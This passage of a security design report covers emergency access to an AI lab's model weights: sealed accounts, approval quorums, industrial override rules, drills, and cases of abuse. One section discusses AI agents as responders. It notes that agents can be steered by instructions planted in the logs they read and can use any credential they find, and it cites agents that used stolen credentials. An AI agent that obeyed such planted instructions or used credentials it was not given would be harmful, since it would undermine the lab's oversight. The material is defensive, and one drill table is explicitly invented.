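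Microsoft advises customers of Entra ID, its login service for companies, to keep at least two sealed emergency accounts. These accounts permanently hold the most powerful role, Global Administrator, and don't rely on any other login system. Staff log in to them with a physical security key or a certificate, using a different method from the one administrators normally use. The credentials must not expire, and staff keep them in fireproof safes in separate places. Microsoft also tells customers to exempt the accounts from sign-in rules that could block them, such as a rule that accepts only company-managed laptops.

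These accounts keep working when most other things have failed, but they give standing access to everything. Anyone who can take a key out of the safe and unlock the key can use them without approval. Microsoft suggests not tying the accounts to individuals, but allows separate accounts for each administrator. The lab should prefer separate accounts because they make it clearer who did what.

Just-in-time elevation leaves no such key to steal, but it can lock everybody out even when no machine has failed. Microsoft describes an organisation where every administrator has to request their role and have somebody approve it. If nobody has chosen approvers, or the chosen ones have left, only administrators with active roles can approve requests. Since none are active, nobody can approve the first request.

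Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025), in *The Data Enclave Advantage*, argue that emergency accounts should have no standing permissions and should only be able to request access. In their proposal, several people approve the request, the system grants access for a short preset period and then withdraws it, and the security team gets an immediate alert. Bistolfi and Georgescu work for AlienGiraffe, the company whose data-access design the paper promotes.

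The paper blames a breach at Microsoft on an account with "exactly this type of elevated access", but by its own description the intruder started from an old test account that had gathered permissions over the years. The breach is a good argument against forgotten accounts but gives little evidence about sealed emergency accounts. Bistolfi and colleagues also don't discuss what happens when the login or approval system itself fails.

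Engineers at Google do. They conclude that emergency credentials can't come from single sign-on or any other service that may be down, unless the company has a simpler substitute for it. They call short-lived credentials a "time bomb" in an outage that outlasts them. If the lab issues 12-hour credentials every 12 hours, an outage may begin minutes before they expire. If it issues 24-hour credentials every 6 hours, everyone always has at least 18 hours left:

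time left in the worst case = lifetime − interval between renewals

The price is that a stolen credential can also work for up to 24 hours.

The lab needs both just-in-time elevation, to handle every emergency in which the login system works, and sealed accounts that can only repair the login system. But somebody who controls the login servers can create a new custodian or reset an existing one's password, so the service that holds the checkpoint keys has to recognise custodians by hardware keys that login administrators can't reissue.

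### Two companies that locked themselves out

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, Facebook's staff ran a command to check capacity on the network that links its data centres. A bug in the tool that should have blocked the command let it through, and it disconnected all the data centres. According to Facebook (2021), the outage took down normal network access and out-of-band access, a separate connection kept for emergencies. It also broke many of the internal tools engineers use to investigate outages.

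Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, but its own security measures slowed them down. The buildings were hard to enter, and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access. The company still judged the trade-off worthwhile, because the security helps every day and such an outage should be rare. It promised stronger testing and drills, but described them only in general terms.

The same reasoning applies to the lab. Waiting three extra hours for access would cost it $216,000 while 16,000 GPUs sit idle. If that happens once every few years, it is a small cost for controls that protect the weights all the time.

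On 18 November 2025, an oversized configuration file crashed the traffic-routing software at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare's login product, Access, relies on that software. Prince (2025) reports in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that most logins through Access failed from the start of the incident until engineers set up a bypass at 13:05, about 97 minutes later. People who were already logged in kept their access.

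Cloudflare protects its own systems with its own products. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that the company's security systems kept staff from the tools they needed during this outage and another in December. Some internal systems that others depended on had also failed.

Cloudflare's emergency paths had been limited to a handful of people and few tools. By the spring of 2026 the company had listed the tools that responders need and built backup authorisation for 18 key services, and on 7 April 2026 it ran a drill with more than 200 staff. It has not published how long they took or what failed.

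For a company whose main risk is an outage, giving more people emergency access makes sense. The lab can do the same for logs and hardware repairs, but it shouldn't for anything that reaches the weights. If any two of 200 people could open that access together, 19,900 different pairs could do it.

### How many people must act together

A quorum is the number of people who must act together before the path opens. Suppose the lab gives keys to five people and requires two. Many of them will be off duty when an emergency starts, so suppose each is reachable with probability 0.7. If p is that probability, n the number of holders and k the quorum, the chance of finding enough people is

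P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of n. For two of five, it is easier to calculate the failures, in which nobody answers or only one person does:

0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ = 0.031

So the path opens 96.9% of the time. The last column below gives the chance that enough holders are compromised to open it, if each has a 1% chance of being dishonest or having had a key stolen.

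| Quorum | Path opens | Groups that could collude | Enough corrupt holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 96.9% | 10 pairs | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 83.7% | 10 trios | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 of 8 | 99.9% | 28 pairs | 1 in 370 |
| 3 of 8 | 98.9% | 56 trios | 1 in 19,000 |
| All of 3 | 34.3% | 1 trio | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 of 3 engineers and 1 of 2 custodians | 88.5% | 6 pairs | 1 in 1,700 |

Going from two of five holders to two of eight cuts failures from one emergency in 32 to one in 775, but nearly triples the number of pairs that could collude. Requiring three of eight creates even more groups that could collude, yet it is more secure than two of five because three corrupt holders are much less likely than two. It also fails less often than two of five, but the lab must train three more people and guard three more keys.

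Engineers at Oracle describe a system that needs three people, in which one holds the password to a store of keys, another holds the password to the emergency key, and a third runs the machine. This is very safe, but if each person could be reached 70% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be available only 34% of the time. Giving each of them an equally reachable deputy would raise that to 75%.

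The quorum in the last row preserves the lab's separation of duty. It is safer than a two-of-five quorum but fails nearly four times as often, so it is better suited to the override that opens a machine with weights loaded than to one for repairing logins.

If the engineer who finds the fault is one of the five holders, she needs only one of the other four, and she will find one 99.2% of the time.

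The lab can enforce a quorum without a login system by splitting the emergency key. In the usual method for a quorum of two, software draws a random straight line whose height at zero is the key, and gives each holder one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point alone reveals nothing about the key. Anyone who rebuilds the key then has all of it, so the lab has to replace the key after each use, as Oracle's engineers do.

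### Why an outage breaks the arithmetic

The formula assumes that holders answer independently of one another. That is wrong in a network outage, because the same fault that leads the lab to call can also cut off all of them. If the outage lowers each person's chance of being reachable from 0.7 to 0.2, at least two of five holders answer only 26% of the time, and at least two of eight only 50%. If it cuts off everyone, the number of holders makes no difference.

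Adding people therefore helps less than making sure that one fault can't stop them all from responding. Microsoft wants any device that staff need for an emergency login to have at least two network paths that won't fail for the same reason, such as the building's wireless network and a mobile provider. The lab should apply the same test to the phones it calls.

Location also affects whether the emergency path opens. Google puts self-contained emergency services in racks in different regions, so that responders in each region can repair the ones they can still reach. Suppose two of the lab's five holders work at site A, two at site B and one at site C. If the network between the sites fails, A and B can each form a quorum, but C can't. If all five holders worked at different sites, no site could form one.

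The most reliable arrangement is to keep two key holders on site at all times. A week has 168 hours and a person works about 40, so covering both positions takes about ten people, allowing for holidays. The lab probably already has technicians on site around the clock, but those who open machines should not also hold keys.

Google also limits where responders may use part of its emergency access. Its internal network normally gives nobody extra trust for being in a Google building. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues say in *Design for Least Privilege* that the override for this rule should work only from "panic rooms", which have additional physical controls. A thief abroad with two stolen keys could not use the override. Responders still have to be able to get into the room, and as Facebook found, gaining physical access takes time.

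### When the login system or an approver is compromised

During a break-in, an intruder who controls the login system can reset an approver's password and approve his own request. A quorum of split keys resists this because it doesn't use the login system.

Approvers' workstations are another weakness. Barrett and colleagues point out that the people in a quorum often all use the same centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who can compromise one may be able to compromise several. Google addresses this by having the person making a risky request confirm it on a separate, hardened phone, which displays the request and returns a signed approval. This stops a thief who controls many workstations but not an insider, who has her own phone, so Google's engineers recommend combining it with approval by a second person.

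Barrett and colleagues warn that even an honest engineer may not feel able to refuse a request from a manager, or from somebody standing over her desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of the approvals. Approvers also judge better when they see the exact action, such as "copy these 40 files to server 20", rather than "administrator for two hours". In a suspected break-in, the lab could have the second person approve each command on the opened machine.

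The approver has to know who is asking. Google's engineers raise the possibility that the attacker is reading the company's chat. The lab should print the holders' phone numbers in advance and have the approver call the engineer back on the printed number.

An intruder can also cause an outage to force the lab onto its emergency path. Google's engineers describe servers that check a central database for cancelled credentials, but accept any properly signed credential when they can't reach it. An attacker who floods the network link can then use cancelled credentials. The engineers recommend that each server keep the latest list of cancelled credentials and use it until a newer one arrives. For the same reason, a system failure at the lab must never reduce the number of people needed to reach the weights.

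Responders may not know at first which kind of emergency they have. During Cloudflare's November outage, its team suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which runs on other companies' machines, happened to fail at the same time. Until the lab knows, it should restrict access to the weights and repair everything else.

### One person to close, two to open

One person on call can cut off a machine that may be copying weights, but opening access requires two people, because the lab can usually reverse a cutoff within hours but can't reverse a theft.

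The objection is that one person can then stop the company. Google's engineers warn that an attacker with partial control could use the system for cancelling credentials to cancel all the company's valid ones. A mistake can also stop a company, as a single command did at Facebook.

Google's engineers suggest having every server check each new list of cancelled credentials and refuse any list that includes its own. Every server would then ignore a list that cancelled them all. The most damage an attacker could do is cancel half of the servers' credentials, which would leave the other half working.

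He can then send another list. On the lab's 2,000 machines, three lists in a row would leave 250 working. If the lab's system accepts only one list every 30 minutes, sending all three takes him an hour, which gives somebody time to notice. The same limit would slow the defenders during a real break-in, so it should apply only to lists that cancel many credentials.

The lab also has to decide what access one person may not shut off alone. If one person could cancel the holders' keys, a single mistake or insider could lock out the people who would reverse the damage. But Google's engineers warn against "special" accounts that nobody can cancel, because a thief who takes one over keeps it. The lab can require two other holders to act together to cancel a holder's key. One person can still suspend the checkpoint keys and cut the cluster's outside connections, which at worst costs the lab $72,000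 an hour until two people agree to restore them.

### AI agents as responders

An AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and acts on its own, could respond to an overnight alert faster than any engineer. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a way to let agents change cloud systems without holding credentials. The agent proposes a change, and a separate system checks it and signs a certificate. A broker then checks that the request matches the certificate, that nobody has cancelled the certificate, and that the target hasn't changed in the meantime. It then creates a short-lived credential for that one change.

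He and Yu, who work at the developer OpenKedge, keep emergency credentials out of this system. Only people hold these credentials, which have separate login, authorisation and auditing, and each use raises an alert. Agents must not share credentials with those people. In tests, the broker rejected all 1,000 attempts in each of nine kinds of attack or failure, but the tests covered the agents' normal route, not the emergency one.

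The broker also refuses requests when it can't check for revoked certificates, and if the broker fails, no agent can change anything. Agents would therefore lose access in the kind of outage the lab needs an emergency path for, and a person would have to take over.

An AI agent at the lab may call the key holders, collect logs and draft the request, but it shouldn't hold a key or count towards the quorum. If an agent asks for access and one engineer approves, only one person has decided, and she may have relied on the agent's account of the problem. An attacker can also plant instructions for the agent in the logs it reads.

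An agent could help most with closing access, because copying the weights inside the cluster can take 80 seconds, less time than a person needs to wake up. The lab could let an agent disconnect up to a few machines an hour and let a person reverse it. Without that cap, an agent that made a mistake could stop the whole run.

An agent that runs under an engineer's own login is harder to control because the system can't tell the agent from the engineer. If she opens an override while a coding assistant is running on her laptop, the assistant may be able to use it too. In the closest real case, the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents used credentials they had stolen. Those agents were intruders, but the attack shows that software can use whatever credentials it can read.

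The lab should therefore keep emergency credentials on hardware keys that need a person's touch, and use them only from a separate computer with no agents on it. Microsoft already asks for designated secure workstations.

Some administrators would give the emergency role to an application as a backup. Merill ran an informal online poll on this in *Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account*, and the 817 votes showed no clear consensus. Giving the role to an application is a poor idea for a lab with weights to protect, because any program that finds the application's secret could use the role.

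### Drills

In September 2012, Google's internal password manager failed. Restarting it required a smart card that was in a safe, and the combination to the safe was in the password manager. The recovery eventually took a power drill (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*). A practice recovery might have found the problem first.

Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* advises testing emergency accounts at least every 90 days, and whenever relevant staff leave or change jobs. The testers log in, carry out an administrative task, confirm that the alerts go off and update the list of people who may use the accounts. Staff should also change the combinations of any safes that hold the credentials, both regularly and after somebody with access leaves. Microsoft warns that a company that skips the tests may learn in a crisis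 that its credentials have expired or that its alerts don't work.

Testing the emergency account does not test whether staff can use it. Google's engineers say that confusion under stress can make emergency tools useless even when the technology works. They advise making practice mandatory and making emergency tools as similar as possible to everyday ones. At Google, staff use the Chrome browser for remote access both day to day and in emergencies.

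Drills also prepare people only for the failures they include. Facebook had regularly rehearsed losing a data centre or a whole region, but had never rehearsed losing the network between all of them. It credits the drills it did run with helping it bring services back without further crashes.

The lab should therefore run its drill at night and block participants from using the login system. The drill should use a dummy checkpoint filled with random numbers, so that nobody accesses real weights for practice. The invented results below are from a drill in which an engineer had 30 minutes to restart a test copy of the login server.

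| Step | Target | What happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach two of five holders | 10 minutes | 25 minutes, because one number belonged to someone who had left | Update the list on the day anyone leaves |
| Open the safe | 5 minutes | The combination was stored behind the login system | Keep a sealed paper copy at another site |
| Log in with the sealed key | 2 minutes | Worked | None |
| Restart the server | 10 minutes | The command broker refused, because it asked the login server who she was | Let the broker recognise the emergency keys by itself |
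| Alert the security team | 1 minute | No alert, because the rule named an old account | Test the alert in every drill |

A quarterly check of the account alone would have passed, because the login worked and all four faults were in the steps around it. The lab should fix the faults, replace the key it used and repeat the drill within days, because it has no working emergency path until then.

Drills also test the guess that holders are reachable 70% of the time. Four drills a year with five holders make 20 calls. If holders answer 14 of them, the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%, and the chance of reaching at least two of the five could be from 76% to 99.9%. Monthly test calls take little effort and would give 60 results a year. If holders answered 42 of those, the range for reaching at least two would narrow to between 89% and 99%. That estimate applies only to nights when the phones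 work.

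## Declaring, limiting and ending an emergency, as industrial control does

The lab's staff now have the keys to open the emergency path, but they still need to know what counts as an emergency, who declares one, and when it ends. Nuclear plants, refineries and power grids have written rules about this, some more than forty years old.

### Why nobody may lock out the operator

NIST's guide to industrial security, SP 800-82 revision 3 (2023), contrasts ordinary computing with "operational technology", the computers that run physical equipment. In ordinary computing, the confidentiality and integrity of data matter most, and a delay or a reboot is often acceptable. In a plant, human safety comes first, followed by protection of the process. Access should be strictly controlled, but the controls should not hinder the person running the equipment. NIST considers any security measure that impairs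 safety unacceptable.

Suppose an operator sees the pressure in a tank rising and mistypes her password three times. An office computer might lock her account for fifteen minutes. IEC 62443-3-3, an international standard for the security functions of control systems, forbids locking accounts that operators need for essential functions, even temporarily.

Some plants also have a safety instrumented system, which uses sensors, logic and devices such as valves to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. It is often independent of the ordinary control system, so a failure in the control system doesn't disable it.

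The only action at the lab that needs the same priority is cutting off a machine that may be copying weights. The person on call must be able to cut the machine off even if her account is locked or the login system is down.

### What the rules let people override

IEC 62443-3-3 describes supervisor override, which lets a supervisor lift the limits on a user's permissions for a set time or until a set sequence of events has finished. It also describes dual approval, which requires two people to agree to an action that could seriously affect the process. The standard advises against dual approval where someone has to act at once, as in an emergency shutdown. It specifies what the equipment must be able to do, and the plant's owner decides who the supervisors are. NIST's guide likewise leaves organisations to adapt its advice to their own plants.

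NERC, the reliability body for the North American power grid, defines which situations count as emergencies. The definition, quoted in Folkerth's *CIP Exceptional Circumstances* (2018), includes a risk of injury or death, natural disasters, civil unrest, actual or imminent equipment failures, and cyber incidents that require emergency assistance. It also covers "similar" conditions, so the list is open-ended. A situation that arises from lack of planning, such as leaving too little time for a vulnerability assessment, doesn't count.

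The standard requires each utility to write its own policy for declaring these circumstances (myctrl.tools, *CIP-003-8 1.2.6*). A declaration suspends only the requirements that mention the exception, such as the rule that a repair crew must have an escort.

The US nuclear rules use a test instead of a list. Until 1983, a plant could not lawfully depart from its licence even in an emergency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1982) gave an example from the Three Mile Island accident. Staff needed to isolate the tanks that inject cooling water while the system was still under substantial pressure, to keep nitrogen out of the core. The plant's technical specifications, the operating limits attached to its licence, prohibited this because nobody had foreseen the need during licensing.

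The resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant take reasonable action that departs from its licence if the action is needed immediately to protect public health and safety and no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent. The NRC chose not to require its own agreement beforehand, arguing that such a requirement would shift responsibility for safety away from the plant, possibly to NRC staff on site who weren't qualified to judge. It promised to review each use afterwards and to punish only unreasonable decisions.

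The NRC was stricter about who at the plant could decide. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky wanted a senior reactor operator to make the decision because he believed ordinary operators weren't trained in the reasons behind the technical specifications. Paragraph (y) now makes a licensed senior operator the lowest rank that may approve a departure. According to the NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available, even those without an operator's licence.

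The rule for security measures, 10 CFR 73.55(p), applies the same test. In the July 2026 text on eCFR, a plant may also suspend security measures in severe weather to protect its guards. The plant must reinstate them "as soon as conditions permit". Only people named in the regulation may approve a suspension. The Duane Arnold plant in Iowa needed an exemption, NRC's *NextEra Energy Duane Arnold, LLC; Duane Arnold Energy Center* (2019), before a certified fuel handler could also approve one.

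| Rule | Who declares | Who must approve | What may give way | Record or report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443-3-3, supervisor override | A supervisor | Nobody else | Limits on a user's permissions | The system's audit log |
| CIP Exceptional Circumstances | Whoever the utility's policy names | Whoever the policy names | Only requirements that mention the exception | The utility's own records, for its auditors |
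| 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) | Plant staff | A licensed senior operator or a superior, beforehand | Licence conditions and technical specifications | Report to the NRC |
| 10 CFR 73.55(p) | Plant staff | A licensed senior operator, beforehand, with the security supervisor's input in severe weather | Physical security measures | Report to the NRC by phone and in writing |

A plant that departs from its technical specifications must notify the NRC within one hour, according to eCFR. Plants must report a suspension of security measures within four hours under eCFR's *Notification of physical security events*, and NRC guidance requires a written follow-up to most such notifications within 60 days. These deadlines may change, because NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes making security rules, including those on notification, more flexible.

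Four hours would be too long at the lab, because an override that opens a machine lasts only two. Its system should therefore alert the custodians and the security team as soon as someone declares an emergency.

### An override left on

None of the nuclear rules above makes a suspension expire automatically after a set time. A 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shows why that matters. The intruders reached a workstation that engineers used to program the plant's safety instrumented system and installed malware that investigators named TRITON. The malware was designed to reprogram the system's Schneider Electric Triconex controllers.

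The controllers have a physical key switch that blocks program changes in the run position and allows them in the program position. According to Schneider Electric, the malware needed the switch to be in the program position, and it was. Leaving it there saves engineers a trip to the cabinet when they expect to make more changes, but it also lets anyone who gets onto the network change the program.

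FireEye, the security company that investigated, reported that some controllers detected a mismatch in their own code and shut the process down safely. The shutdown led the plant's owner to investigate. Without that mismatch, the intruders might have stayed longer in the plant's safety system.

Turning the key back would have blocked further programming but would not have removed malware that was already loaded. Researchers who analysed TRITON found that its implant was designed to accept commands whatever the key's position.

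The lab could make the same mistake after a repair. If an engineer logs in to a training machine to fix a fault and leaves her session open afterward, a thief who takes over her laptop the next day can use that session. For the controllers, FireEye advised leaving the key in the program position only during scheduled programming, and Schneider Electric recommended an alarm whenever the key is in that position. The lab can go further and make the override end automatically.

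### Conditions and declarers at the lab

The table adds rules to the lab's policy for when staff may switch on level 1 (the sealed checkpoint copy), level 2 (one opened training machine) and the lockdown. It also covers the sealed accounts for repairing the login system.

| Condition | What opens or closes | Who declares | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage holding the newest good checkpoint reports read errors | Level 1 | Shift lead, or the on-call engineer if nobody answers | 8 hours |
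| A numerical fault that the command broker and existing tools can't locate | Level 2, one machine | Shift lead | 2 hours |
| Responders have to inspect a machine that an intruder may have used | Level 2, that machine | Shift lead | 2 hours |
| The login system is down | Sealed accounts, for the login servers only | Two key holders | 12 hours |
| Someone may be copying weights | Lockdown | Anyone on call | Two people lift it |

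The list of reasons for opening the path is closed, with no "or similar" at the end. Someone could use those words to justify a poor reason, and nobody is likely to argue late at night. A nuclear regulator can't use a closed list, because the next accident may be one nobody has thought of and a forbidden action could save lives. At the lab, refusing access because of a gap in the list usually means losing computing time.

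The lab still needs a way to handle faults that nobody foresaw. The nuclear system has a separate process for cases that are costly but not dangerous. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes a plant that would have to shut down over a temporary breach of its technical specifications, with no benefit to safety. If the emergency rule doesn't cover the case, the plant can ask the NRC not to enforce the requirement.

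The lab could similarly let the head of security and the head of infrastructure together add a condition to the list for 24 hours. If reaching both of them takes two hours and the whole cluster sits idle, the delay costs $144,000. Without this option, an engineer with an unusual fault would probably pick the nearest condition on the list, as staff in Porto seem to have done with the fixed reasons on their screen. If the two heads keep adding the same condition, the lab should make it permanent.

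A release deadline or an unfilled shift on the custodians' rota should not be on the list of emergencies, because both are ordinary problems that arise from poor planning.

The rota should name the shift lead so everyone knows who can declare an emergency that night. Like a senior reactor operator, she needs training in the reasons behind the rules. The lab should not copy the part of the nuclear rule that passes the decision to anyone more senior. An executive who isn't on the rota may know little about how someone could steal the weights and would be hard for staff to refuse. At a reactor, a senior manager may have useful authority over other departments, but the lab's shift lead can phone the manager for help.

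A declaration takes a minute to fill in. It lists the condition, the machine or files, the start and expiry times, and the normal method that staff tried first. The last item comes from the nuclear test of whether an action within the rules would be enough. For a numerical fault, the shift lead would write that the checkpoint scanner ran and found nothing.

An override still needs approval after an emergency is declared. At level 2, the shift lead declares the emergency and a custodian approves the login. If no custodian answers, the shift lead may do both, because the engineer who made the request is still a second person.

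### How long an emergency should last

If nobody remembers to close an emergency, the path stays open until it expires. Suppose the lab has four real emergencies a month, or 48 a year, and each ends at a random point in its allotted time. With a two-hour expiry, the path would stay open needlessly for an average of an hour each time, or about 48 hours a year. With an eight-hour expiry, the yearly total would be about 192 hours.

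A level 2 session can't leak much data in either case, because copying the 63 gigabytes of weights on one machine would take nearly six days at 1 megabit a second. A short expiry mainly protects against other risks, such as a thief taking over an open session or installing software that remains after the session ends, and approvers who stop paying attention.

Longer work suits a longer expiry period. Investigations of numerical errors at Meta took from several hours to several days. With a two-hour expiry, a two-day investigation would need 23 renewals, and after the first few the renewer would probably approve them without checking. If the run stood idle for ten minutes each time while staff searched for a renewer, the delays would cost $276,000. The system should therefore ask for a renewal half an hour before the session expires.

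The lab could allow three renewals, for a total of eight hours, about the length of a shift. After that, the next shift lead would have to declare the emergency again, so that someone who hasn't just spent a shift on the problem decides whether the machine still needs to be open. The two-day investigation would then need six declarations.

Someone other than the declarer and the engineer should grant each renewal, ideally a custodian who hasn't worked on the incident, because the people doing the repair want to finish it and tend to believe they nearly have. The renewer should see what the engineer has done so far, how much data has left the machine, and what remains to be done. If no renewer answers, the session ends, and the lab accepts that the cluster will sit idle until one does.

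Level 1 can last longer because it exposes only encrypted files. If the checkpoint with its training state is 6 terabytes, copying it at 10 gigabits a second takes 80 minutes. Failing disks may deliver only a quarter of that speed, and the copy would then take more than five hours. An expiry during the copy could lose the checkpoint, so the lab should let a copy already under way finish but refuse new ones. This uses the other option in the IEC standard, an override that ends when a sequence of events has finished.

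Access through the sealed accounts lasts 12 hours because expiry during the repair would lock out the only people who could finish it. The accounts reach only the login servers, so a long period is less risky.

A lockdown should not expire, because an intruder could wait for it to end. But a lockdown can keep a stopped run idle, so the system should call the shift lead every hour to check whether the lab still needs it.

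The engineer has administrator rights on the machine she opened and could change its clock, so the gateway that carries her session should measure the time and cut the connection when the limit is reached.

### Closing the emergency

Closing the emergency starts when the repair is done or the time runs out, whichever comes first. It has to include more than switching off the override, because an implant like TRITON's could remain. The times below are examples.

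1. **End every session, within five minutes.** The system withdraws the permission, closes the engineer's logins and stops any program she started. A program left running in the background can outlast the login.
2. **Restore the suspended controls and test them, within an hour.** These include alarms, monitoring and caps on outgoing data. The nuclear rule on eCFR similarly requires a test before security equipment goes back into service after a repair.
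3. **Change the credentials, within three hours.** Staff replace the emergency key and every password or token that the opened machine held.
4. **Reinstall the opened machine, the same day.** It gets no checkpoint keys until this is done. After a suspected break-in, staff wait until investigators have copied the machine's memory.
5. **Account for every copy, within 24 hours.** A custodian compares the log with the files on the destination disks, then deletes the sealed copy or takes it into the custodians' storage. Staff also look for temporary files, memory dumps and diagnostic output.
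6. **Sign the closure.** A custodian who took no part in the repair confirms each step, and the record goes to the reviewer.

Short deadlines leave less time for a thief to use a stolen token, but tired people make mistakes at five in the morning, and a hurried change can break the run they have just repaired. Replacing the credentials that a training job uses may force it to restart. If the job saves a checkpoint every 2.2 hours, a restart at a random moment loses about 1.1 hours of training, worth roughly $80,000. The third step allows three hours so that the lab can wait for the next save, since a restart just after it loses almost nothing. While it waits, the lab can limit those credentials to the job's own machines. If it suspects theft, it should replace them at once and accept the loss.

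Reinstalling the machine and searching for copies can wait until the day shift, provided the machine stays disconnected and the copies stay encrypted. The lab treats the emergency as open until the custodian signs. Until then, it stays on the on-call screen and the alarm sounds again at every shift change.

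## How emergency paths are abused and what gives it away

The lab's rules for opening and closing the path work when the people using it are honest. Someone who wants the access for another purpose will try to fake an emergency, such as a failing disk. In the cases below, employees and intruders misused emergency access or other powerful access, and none of the cases was discovered through a review of overrides.

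### Curiosity under cover of urgency

In January 2018, staff at HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, looked up a Dutch celebrity who was a patient there. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the hospital's controls (*Toegang tot digitale patiëntdossiers door medewerkers van het HagaZiekenhuis*, 2019) and then fined it (*Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete*, 2019). The hospital found that 197 people had opened the patient's record. It first reported that 100 of them had no right to, and later corrected this to 85.

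The hospital's record system had an emergency button, which staff also called "Breaking the glass". When someone looked up a patient their department wasn't treating, or opened notes from a specialism they had no rights to, a warning appeared, and they could continue by giving a reason.

The regulator's investigation report gives no figure for how many of the 85 used the button. In April 2018 the hospital found that it had set many staff permissions too broadly, so some of the 85 may have opened the record without seeing the warning. A review of overrides would have missed anyone who did.

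The hospital investigated because of the number of times staff had opened this one record. The system logged every access, but nothing searched the log for outliers or raised an alert when a count passed a limit. Between January and October 2018, the hospital checked only the celebrity's record on its own initiative. It checked six others because patients or employees asked, and found nothing wrong in them.

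The hospital's written policy called for regular checks of emergency-button use, without defining "regular", and for a random check of one patient's record every two months. The hospital had 28,500 admissions in 2017. If each was a different patient, any one patient's record would have a 1 in 4,750 chance of being among the six randomly checked in a year.

Checking a record was slow because somebody had to work out, for each line of the log, whether the person listed belonged to the patient's treatment team. The hospital estimated that the first steps took eight hours, a third to a half of the whole check, so checking one record took 16 to 24 hours.

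The hospital later proposed a weekly check of every record opened through the button, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepted this as systematic enough for emergency access. The regulator still required far more than six checks a year for records that staff opened with their normal permissions. It fined the hospital €460,000 for the unchecked logs and for allowing logins with only a password, though GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Haga Hospital* page lists the fine as €350,000.

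A second Dutch hospital, OLVG, had the same weakness. Computable reported that it automatically recorded who opened which record but didn't check those logs often enough. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines OLVG hospital for inadequate protection of medical records*, OLVG introduced a fixed procedure for reviewing them during the regulator's investigation.

The newest model's checkpoint is the lab's equivalent of the celebrity's record. The lab should count how many different people open it each week, with or without an override. It could also store a decoy, a file of random numbers labelled as an unreleased model. Nobody needs the file for their work, so anyone who opens it should have to explain why.

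### Repair access used for private ends

In 2010 Google dismissed a site reliability engineer, whose job was to maintain its services and fix them when they failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Google fires employee for snooping on users* reported that he had allegedly read private information about four teenagers he met through a technology group in Seattle, relying on the gossip website Gawker for the details. Google confirmed that it dismissed him for breaking its privacy policies but declined to describe what he did.

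He probably didn't need to override anything. Silicon UK repeats a former Google engineer's remark to Gawker that people in this job had "unfettered access to users' accounts for the services they oversee". If so, the only record that could have distinguished his snooping from a repair was the list of accounts he opened, and somebody would have had to compare it with the faults he was working on.

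Google fired an engineer after parents and children complained that he had used data he had accessed to harass them, according to The Independent's *Google engineer fired for snooping on emails*. The engineer was the second employee Google had dismissed for this kind of breach, and the company promised to monitor its staff more closely.

The lab can't count on complaints to reveal a theft of weights, because copying them leaves the originals unchanged and no customer would notice. The lab might learn of the theft only if the model turned up somewhere else, which wouldn't happen if the thief used it privately.

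A review of emergency access has to compare what an engineer opened with what the repair required. Suppose she gets access to machine 412 to find a numerical fault, and the session record shows her listing the files of a different model. There may be a good reason, but the fault she reported doesn't explain why she looked at those files.

### Intruders with a powerful account

Midnight Blizzard, a Russian group also known as APT29 or Cozy Bear, carried out the Microsoft breach that Bistolfi and colleagues blame on emergency-style access. According to iTnews' *Russian threat group crafted malicious OAuth apps to breach Microsoft*, the group tried likely passwords on many accounts until it got into one in an old test environment that didn't require a second login factor.

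From there the intruders took over an old test application. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) says this application still had elevated access to the company's corporate systems. They created more applications and a user account that could approve them, and gave the applications a role that allowed access to employees' mailboxes, including those of senior executives.

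Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024. The logins were hard to pick out because the group had spread them over many home internet connections. Microsoft found the intruders by reviewing activity in its mailbox service and its audit logs, and by using what it already knew about the group, according to SC Media's *Microsoft fell victim to OAuth attack it issued warning about*.

The lab could look for the same pattern on its emergency path. An engineer who restarts the login server rarely needs to create a new user or give an application new permissions, so either action during an override should raise an alert.

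Microsoft warns that intruders can keep their access through applications even after they lose the account they first took over. To close an emergency, lab staff therefore have to change the credentials on the opened machine and also find and remove every account, key and permission created while the path was open.

Other intruders use existing accounts. Bistolfi and colleagues describe how thieves logged in to customer accounts at the data company Snowflake with stolen passwords and took terabytes of data using ordinary database commands. A legitimate user might have run any one of those commands, so the amount of data taken was a better clue than the commands.

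Bistolfi and colleagues also mention a theft at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX that involved a SIM swap, in which an attacker gets a victim's phone number moved to his own SIM card. The lab's approvers confirm a request by calling the engineer on a printed number, so after a SIM swap they would reach the attacker. The call should therefore only supplement the engineer's hardware key, and preferably the approver should know her voice.

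### Emergencies that were not real

False emergencies are hard to document because a successful one leaves the same record as a real one. In Porto, for example, nobody could tell from the log which claims of urgency were true. At HagaZiekenhuis, those of the 85 who used the emergency button had to give a reason, though none had a valid one.

An insider at the lab could invent a fault, but the monitoring would show no such fault. She could cause a real one, for example by pulling out a drive. She could also wait for a fault she did not cause and then do more than the repair needs. The last approach is the hardest to catch, since everything in her declaration is true.

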